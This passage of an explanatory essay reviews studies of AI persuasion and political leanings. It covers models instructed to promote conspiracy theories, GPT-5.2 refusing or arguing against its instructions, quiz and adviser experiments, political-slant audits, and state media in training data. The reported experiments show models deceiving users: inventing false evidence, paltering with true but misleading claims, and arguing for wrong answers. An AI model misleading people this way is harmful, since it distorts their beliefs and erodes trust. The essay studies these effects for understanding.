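So when GPT-4o was free to lie, the direction of the effect depended almost entirely on its instructions, as the amplification view predicts. The experiments had no control group, but *Just the Facts* suggests that an unrelated conversation would have changed little.

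In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after debunking but only 7% did after promotion, a difference the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But some of the gap may reflect people's starting points, which averaged around 55. Someone who starts at 65 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by 40.

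Participants also gave the AI better ratings when it misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking model's 3.84. For the novelty of the information, the scores were 6.15 and 5.14 out of 10. They thought the two models were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). Ratings of the standard model followed the same pattern, though the difference in trust was less certain. This is probably because people had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them. User ratings would therefore be a poor way to tell which of two models is misleading people.

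### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, standard GPT-4o no longer had permission to invent evidence and was given a *truth constraint*, an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Promotion now raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered it by 10.98. The steerable part shrank to 7.8 points, and a lean of 3.2 points away from the theory appeared.

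Part of this lean arose because the model did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In these conversations, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Where the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's effect. So a little over half of the drop in the average effect, from 11.9 to 4.55 points, came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from the conversations where the model did not promote the theory. This split is only approximate, because the theories the model did argue for may have been the more believable ones, and because the samples for the standard and truth-constrained models were recruited separately.

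Even under the truth constraint, the model raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. An opponent of the tram could truthfully say that its budget has doubled since the first proposal, but leave out that the route has doubled in length. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points with safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 under the truth constraint. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a conversation may find no errors.

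The increase in belief was reversible, at least right away. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI may have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the earlier conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. With the standard model, belief ended 3.2 points below the start. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails finished at 10%.

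In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims from the debunking conversations, and the debunking effect survived. This suggests that people weren't simply agreeing with whichever AI spoke last. But the conditions for correction were ideal, since it came within minutes from a program that had the whole transcript and the misleading model's instructions. Someone who reads a persuasive falsehood at home usually gets no such correction.

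### Four models with permission to lie

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to talk with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2, which were among the leading models at the time. Each model had its developer's default safeguards and received the same instructions, which allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote | Conversations in which it did promote | Claims rated false |
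|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

When told to debunk the theory, Claude lowered belief in it by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. The steerable part was about 20 points for all three models. Their leans were much smaller, at 3.1 points toward the theory for Claude, 1.2 toward it for Grok and 4.6 away from it for Gemini.

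Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 had a directional tendency strong enough to override an explicit instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and explicitly refused in another 15.6%, so people came away believing the theory less. If its effect when debunking was in the same range as the other three models', between 17 and 25 points, its steerable part would be only about 2 to 6 points, and its lean about 16 to 20 points away from the theory.

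The invented evidence doesn't seem to have made the other models more persuasive. Of the three that complied, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and moved belief toward the theories the most, while Gemini had the largest share and moved it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but fabrication didn't detectably make Llama 3.1 405B more persuasive either.

### What people would post

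Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2.

Promotion had a much smaller effect than debunking. The proportion of people who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after talking with Claude and by 8.5 after talking with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It showed no detectable change after Gemini and fell by 20.8 points after GPT-5.2. In the conversations where the model did as instructed, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

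Differences in belief can't explain this asymmetry, since it also appeared among people whose belief hadn't moved toward the model's side. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, AI-generated falsehoods might spread less readily than the belief results suggest, although the posts were hypothetical. It is also hard to tell whether people were avoiding false claims or disreputable ones. Conspiracy theories are mostly false but also disreputable, and people might be just as reluctant to post a disreputable claim that is true.

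### Questions with known answers

Quiz questions avoid some of these problems, because nobody's reputation depends on them and the researchers know the right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. For each question, they randomly assigned a persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong ones. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the figures were 8.3 and 17.5.

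Truth has a clear advantage when each effect is measured against the share of answers it could have changed. Claude's honest arguments eliminated 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made (12.2 out of 29.8), while its dishonest ones eliminated 22% of the correct answers (15.1 out of 70.2). For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%. A natural explanation is that some people knew the answer and couldn't be talked out of it. Deception seems to have a slight edge in percentage points, but people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse.

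Testing that explanation requires knowing how sure people were beforehand. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and recorded their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

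In the first two experiments, the final conversation was about a question the participant was unsure of, and whether the model argued for a true or a false answer made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. When Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments, they found that the advantage of true answers depended on the participant's confidence. When people were 50% confident in their initial answer, the model was about equally good at moving them toward a true or a false one. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60% with people who were initially right, but only from 83% to 77% with people who were initially wrong.

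Confidence therefore helps people only when they are right, and 45% of the initial answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they aren't sure of, and when participants were unsure, AI was no more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the adviser stated an answer without arguing for it, people were as likely to accept a false one as a true one, so discussion seems to expose some of the weaknesses of a false position. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, a smaller gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

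Some of the truth advantage came from the models giving up their assigned position, which they did in 8% of the conversations where it was false and in only one of the 1,467 where it was true. GPT-5 never did so. Without these concessions, the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance, but the pattern with confidence remains, so listeners probably account for that pattern.

Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked. The models may argue better for the answer they would give anyway, and the advantage of arguing for the truth would then disappear on questions they get wrong. The human advisers provide some evidence against this explanation, since they argued for true answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

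### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

Even if people can't spot individual false claims, they might learn to avoid an adviser that keeps misleading them. Jones and colleagues had some advisers argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations and others argue for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. In a later experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with confidence. With feedback, the adviser with a good record still talked 67% of participants out of the right answer, compared with 21% for the adviser with a bad record.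 Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants without feedback resisted some false claims earlier, when they felt sure of the answer, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the adviser later. Participants who realised that their adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

Liu and colleagues found somewhat more learning. With each of the ten questions, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, while their willingness to follow its right advice hardly changed. Unlike participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, they earned money for correct answers, so having something at stake may make people more watchful. But in both studies, the adviser was wrong far more often than an ordinary chatbot would be. People would find it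 much harder to notice a model that misled them on one subject and was accurate on nearly everything else.

### What belongs to listeners and what belongs to training

On conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for the theory as when it argued against it, and Claude, Grok and Gemini showed small differences in different directions. If listeners could generally tell true arguments from false ones, every model would have been more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Listeners protect the truth only in narrower ways, by holding on to right answers they are already sure of, being cautious about what they post, and discounting an adviser once someone has shown them its mistakes. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move both toward the theory and away from it. Listeners who can't reliably recognize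 false arguments also give a persuader little reason to be careful, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues saw when they made models more persuasive.

Training is the most likely explanation for GPT-5.2's behaviour. Standard GPT-4o, made by the same company and given the same kind of instructions, promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. Differences between participants can't account for a gap that large. The experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 specifically to behave this way or whether the behaviour followed from some broader change.

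The truth constraint, by contrast, depends on whoever writes the instructions. An operator could put one in a system prompt to make a chatbot harder for its users to misuse, but a propagandist would leave it out. A propagandist would also avoid GPT-5.2, since three other leading models followed their instructions.

A model that overrides its user in favour of the truth is favouring what it was trained to treat as true. This makes no difference for the moon landing, but participants also brought up the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute. On questions like that, the same tendency could push people toward a premature conclusion. Anyone who hopes that chatbots will spread expert views is relying on developers to know which questions experts have settled.

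## Do models have leanings of their own?

GPT-5.2's resistance to arguing for conspiracy theories was easy to interpret because fact-checkers could say which side was right. Most political questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers must first define what counts as a leaning. The same model can be classified as left-wing, centrist or balanced depending on the definition.

### How researchers measure slant

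The tram can illustrate the main ways to test a model for leanings. In a *forced-choice questionnaire*, the model picks from a few fixed answers to say whether it agrees that the town should build the tram. Researchers can then compare its answers with those of voters or politicians who filled in the same questionnaire. Few people use a chatbot this way, so other researchers set *open writing tasks*, such as a letter to the editor about the tram, and have a grader judge which side each text favours. In a *paired-prompt* test, the model writes the best case for the tram and the best case against it, and the grader checks whether it did both equally well. Researchers can also ask supporters of different parties which way an answer leans, or count how often the model refuses.

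Questionnaires and neutral writing tasks mostly measure a model's default behaviour, which is what the resident encounters. Paired prompts test whether two campaigners on opposite sides would get equal help, and ratings record what readers notice. None of these methods measures whether anyone's beliefs change.

The same set of texts can support two different conclusions. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked Grok 4.3 for 77 pieces of writing on the proposal that Sweden introduce a third legal gender. A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted them.

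| Grok's text | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only in favour | 11 | +2 |
| Mostly in favour | 1 | +1 |
| Balanced or neutral | 25 | 0 |
| Mostly against | 17 | −1 |
| Only against | 20 | −2 |
| Refusal | 3 | none |

One method looks for a category that covers at least half of the texts. None does, so by this measure Grok has no clear tendency, and its most common response is a balanced text. The other method averages the scores, leaving out refusals, which gives (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74 = −0.46, so by this measure Grok leans against the proposal. Both calculations are correct. A person who asks Grok once has about a one-in-three chance of getting a balanced text and a nearly even chance of getting one that argues against the proposal.

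### Six models before the Swedish election

Bruinsma and colleagues ran this exercise on 107 proposals ahead of Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. Most came from three popular online voting guides, which match users with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three framings: neutral, "a good idea" and "a bad idea". In July and August 2026, they collected about 148,000 texts from Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large and the GPT model that OpenAI then listed as its latest for chat.

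Under the neutral framing, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Most of Grok's texts were entirely in favour on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's were entirely in favour on 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this enthusiasm. One of the "neutral" prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already requests one side. On average, the five models other than Grok favoured both introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. The differences between models are more informative, since all six received the same prompts.

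| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

Grok was more conservative than the others on every row, including the two where the conservative answers point in opposite directions. A habit of agreeing with the prompt can't produce that pattern. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects the pattern with Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his views.

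The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

The distances are also hard to interpret. Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal but never 0, so a model that always wrote balanced texts would be one point away from a party with a mild position and two points away from a party with a strong one. It would look closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, even though it agreed with none of them. The human check of the grading model's labels was also unfinished.

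Explicit instructions mostly overrode the defaults. When told that a proposal was a good idea, the models argued for it in 83% to 93% of their texts, depending on the model. When told it was a bad idea, every model argued against it in at least 97%. So a campaigner could get text arguing either side from any of these models, including Grok.

### A questionnaire and a ballot

Most earlier audits used questionnaires and usually placed models left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether that result holds for decisions on specific laws. Sixty-six models answered the questionnaire from the Swiss voting guide Smartvote, which 184 elected members of the country's National Council had also completed. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no in 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, based on text from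 the government's official booklets. The test used four languages and three levels of detail, from a summary paragraph to the full text with arguments from both sides.

All 66 models fell within a narrow region left of the average parliamentarian. Their answers generally agreed most with those of left-wing parties and least with those of the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the referenda, however, most models' answers were closest to the positions of two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP.

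Barmettler measured the change by correlating each party's position from left to right with how much a model agreed with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from left to right. Among the eight models with usable results on both tests, the correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 in the referenda. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referenda. How far left a model was on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it agreed with in the referenda.

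Barmettler favors the explanation that models agree with progressive principles in their answers but respond more cautiously when a specific bill brings trade-offs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to vote against change will often disagree with them even if it isn't right-wing. Grok 4.20 fits this description well. It voted no in 45 of the 48 referenda, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. Mistral Large voted no in 40.

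The explanation works less well for the other six, which voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time in German. It also fits poorly with the prompts, since the questionnaire items came with arguments for and against, while the main version of the referendum task had only a summary. The two tests also covered different proposals, so the issues themselves may explain some of the shift. Giving the models the same proposals in both formats would separate these possibilities. The study does show that a left-leaning questionnaire score is not enough to predict how a model will answer on a specific law.

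Two Swiss citizens with the same question could also get opposite advice because they asked in different languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages in 98% of the referenda, but Mistral did so in only half. Mistral answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, though it also refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

### When a model declines to take a position

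The ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the short German questions, so Barmettler had to leave it out of the comparison. It refused only 13% when given the full booklet. A study that drops refusals measures only the answers a model gave, while one that counts them as neutral makes a model that rarely answers look moderate.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. In 7,500 scripted conversations, simulated users with randomly assigned political views asked six models about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. On abortion, the user asked whether it should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two grading models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the model gave no view of its own, even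 if it summarised both sides at length.

By that definition, GPT-5.5 refused in 7% of its abortion replies, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 76%, Grok 4.3 in 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 92% and Google's open model Gemma 4 in 100%. When users had revealed nothing about themselves, GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.8, above the 4-to-6 range that Timoneda had set in advance as neutral.

Among the replies that took a position, Grok's were mostly restrictive and Mistral's mostly permissive, and several models' answers also shifted with the user's politics. Scoring refusals as 5 makes every model except GPT-5.5 look moderate, and it can also hide changes between versions. Grok 3 averaged 5.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.7 under this scoring, but when they took a position with strongly liberal users, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 and Grok 4.3 averaged below 5. The last two averages are based on the minority of conversations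 in which Grok answered, and on one grader's scores.

GPT was the most balanced model in the Swedish study and the most opinionated in Timoneda's. The studies covered different versions, languages and issues, but they also used different tasks. Models wrote essays and posts in the Swedish study, and were asked for their own opinions in Timoneda's. The same product may therefore have quite different defaults for a user who wants a briefing and one who wants a verdict.

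### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had 10,007 Americans judge the slant of the answers in pairs, without saying which model had written which. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Readers rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers.

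The study is good evidence that American readers could detect a lean in the models of early 2025. Readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, but that is less likely here because the researchers chose questions that are mostly about values. Democrats also had little reason to report a slant toward their own party unless they saw one. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant readers saw, especially among Republicans, so an operator could have removed some of it without retraining the model.

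Barmettler suggests that such perceptions may not match how models answer on concrete policies. But the American readers were judging by American politics, and an answer that is centrist in Switzerland could easily seem left-wing to them.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts for the test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded. One of OpenAI's own models graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without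 good reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral prompts and more on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal prompts producing more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

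Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for a persuasive essay from each side. A Claude model graded whether the two responses were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Newer models have replaced these, including Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as performing much like its predecessors on prompts about bias.

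A high score here means that both campaigners get good help. A model could score perfectly and still favour the tram when the resident asks a neutral question. "Refusal" also has a narrower meaning than in Timoneda's audit, because a balanced summary generally counts as an answer. Under this definition, Anthropic found that its two Claude models refused 3–5% of requests.

Companies that test themselves choose the definition of bias, the prompts and the grader, and they have reasons to want a good result. Anthropic published its test while defending itself against political criticism, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims", according to Fortune (2025). However, Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models and released the test for others to run. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time when grading the same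 material, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

However, two graders can agree and still share a blind spot. They can also follow the same instructions differently. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

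System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, also make comparisons harder. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, which Anthropic says can make a substantial difference. Bruinsma and colleagues, Barmettler and Timoneda tested the commercial models through developer APIs, which generally lack the system prompts used in the companies' own apps, so their results may differ from what people see in those apps.

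### Leanings outside party politics

Some tendencies don't fit on a left-right scale. In the Swiss referenda, for example, Grok and Mistral favoured the status quo. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that, in Lerner and Yvon's work on European Parliament speeches, models translated speeches from the traditional parties of left and right better than those from the radical left and the far right. They also translated the Greens' speeches poorly, so distance from the centre doesn't fully explain the pattern. Readers who rely on these translations get a worse version of some politicians' arguments, even if they never ask the model for an opinion.

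*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a study in which models, when asked in English, tended to favor democratic leaders over authoritarian ones. This is a leaning even though few people in democracies would object to it.

Models can also be biased when they judge political slant. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Most of the audits above used models as graders, and a grader that misses one side's slant will make a model that leans that way look more neutral than it is.

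A model's lean can depend on the subject, which an average can hide. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's. The same was true of only about half of Democrats. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference, with Grokipedia placing the most conservative politicians further right than Wikipedia did and the most liberal ones further left. Because the study measured Grokipedia against Wikipedia, it can't establish which encyclopedia describes the politicians more accurately.

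### Neutral compared with what?

Measuring a model's leaning requires a reference point, such as the midpoint between the parties, the median citizen's view, or what the evidence supports.

Three Swedish parties strongly favoured a third legal gender, four strongly opposed it and one mildly opposed it, for an average score of −0.38. Grok's −0.46 was very close to that average, while the other models' +0.83 was more than a point away. Measured from the middle of the scale instead, Grok leaned against a third legal gender and the other models leaned more strongly in favour. Giving larger parties more weight would probably lower the party average further, since the Social Democrats, the largest party, were among the opponents.

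The party midpoint also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and they suggest that Sweden's politics are further left. A company that sells one model in both countries can't match both midpoints with the same answers.

The median citizen may disagree with the parties and is harder to place politically. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with American voters on 46 policy questions from a large 2022 survey. Its main left-right scale captured only 32% of the variation in the voters' answers, so a voter in the middle of that scale might hold strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others. The models also answered while pretending to be voters, so their answers may reflect how they portray voters more than their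 default leanings.

Referenda are a more direct measure of what the majority wants, although a majority can be wrong about a fact. GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss result in 98% of the votes and Grok in 60%. But the models' training data probably included news coverage of many of these results, and too few votes came after the models' release to rule out memorization.

The three standards can diverge widely on climate change. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that warming is serious and caused by humans, one party's voters average 9, the other's average 4, and the median citizen is at 7. The party midpoint is then 6.5. Timoneda's audit set the target at 10, following the scientific consensus, and found that Grok 4.3 averaged 9.6 when users had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.8 when they were strongly sceptical. Measured against the party midpoint, the answers to sceptics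 were almost neutral and the answers to users who had revealed nothing leaned toward the first party, but measured against the scientific consensus, the answers to sceptics were the biased ones.

Evidence can't settle whether abortion should be legal, so for that question Timoneda instead used a neutral range around the middle of the scale. Using both standards is reasonable, but someone has to decide which standard applies to each question. Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration's demand for AI "free from ideological bias" came without guidance on how to define or measure it.

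Comparing models with each other avoids part of this problem, because the gap between them is the same size wherever a researcher puts neutral. On the issue of a third legal gender, Grok and the other five models were 1.29 points apart. All six models received the same prompts, so neither the users' aims nor the facts about the issue can explain the gap.

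## Where do a model's leanings come from, and who can change them?

The gap between Grok and the other models in the Swedish study must come from how their companies built or configured them. A company chooses the text for pretraining, decides which answers to reward in post-training, writes a system prompt, and often connects the model to a search engine. Any of these steps can make a model lean one way, sometimes unintentionally, and people outside the company can influence some of the steps.

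### State media in the training text

Governments that control the press publish huge amounts of repetitive text, often free to read, and companies that train models on web pages collect a lot of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this text from training data to chatbot answers, mostly for China. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through an official app, then looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

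To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that "China is a democratic country". Unscripted state news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction.

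The effect was strongest in Chinese, which let the researchers test commercial models whose training data is secret. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

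The researchers then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in that language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. This result is weaker evidence about the cause than the Llama experiment, because countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways.

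These models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated several of the tests on newer models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. In the original study, the pattern across countries also held when the comparison language was Chinese or Spanish instead of English, so a slant specific to English text is unlikely to explain it.

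Speakers of small languages are probably the most exposed to state media's influence on models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest in languages that are rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

A developer can try to filter this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda from their data, partly because Russian law suppresses other views on certain topics, which leaves the state's view overrepresented. Blocking official websites would not be enough, because other sites copy their wording. In CulturaX, only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state text came from a known government or news site. Someone also has to decide which governments' media to remove, and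 that choice can introduce a slant too.

### What raters reward

Human ratings shape a chatbot through a reward model, as Timoneda explains. The reward model learns to predict how raters would rank several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers about the tram, one leaning for it and one against, and choose the one leaning for it 55% of the time, which is odds of 55 to 45. A standard version of the method raises these odds to the power of 1/β, where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the model started with no preference, the odds become (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model leans toward the tram in 88% of its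 answers. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a company could still produce a marked slant from a preference its raters barely noticed.

Written guidelines for raters reduce the problem but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide which political questions have a right answer and whose views deserve consideration. Some companies use a model to do part of the rating, which saves money but can pass on the rating model's weaknesses, such as the difficulty an earlier audit found in recognising far-right content.

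The cleanest way to measure what post-training contributes is to ask a model the same political questions before and after it. The Llama experiment instead varied the pretraining text and gave every version the same English-language post-training. The versions still differed afterward, so ordinary post-training doesn't automatically erase a leaning that a model picked up earlier. A company that trained specifically against the leaning might remove more of it.

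Comparisons between releases of a product are easier to make but harder to interpret, because the company could have changed the training text, the ratings, the filters or all of them. In February 2026, Timoneda had simulated users press Grok 3 twice about abortion. It took a position mostly when the user was liberal, and did so with 68% of the moderate liberals. In July, Grok 4.3 took a position with 62% of the moderate conservatives. Timoneda points out that an outsider can't tell whether xAI, the company that makes Grok, intended the result.

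### DeepSeek and official positions

The Chinese company DeepSeek operates under a government that has firm views on what its models should say. Messing had another model compare answers about China from nine current models in pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. In spot checks, its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

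Training on Chinese-language state text would explain a pro-China lean that was strong in Chinese and weaker in English, as in the Llama experiment. But DeepSeek's English answers favoured China more than those of the other eight models, which suggests an additional cause. This could be an unusual mix of English training data or post-training to satisfy Chinese regulators. The ranking doesn't show which, or how large the gap was between DeepSeek and the other models.

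Companies can also keep a model from answering at all. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. Refusals like these can come from a separate filter that blocks certain questions before they reach the model, rather than from the model itself.

### Grok's system prompt

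On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white people there are victims of an organised killing campaign. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the theory instead.

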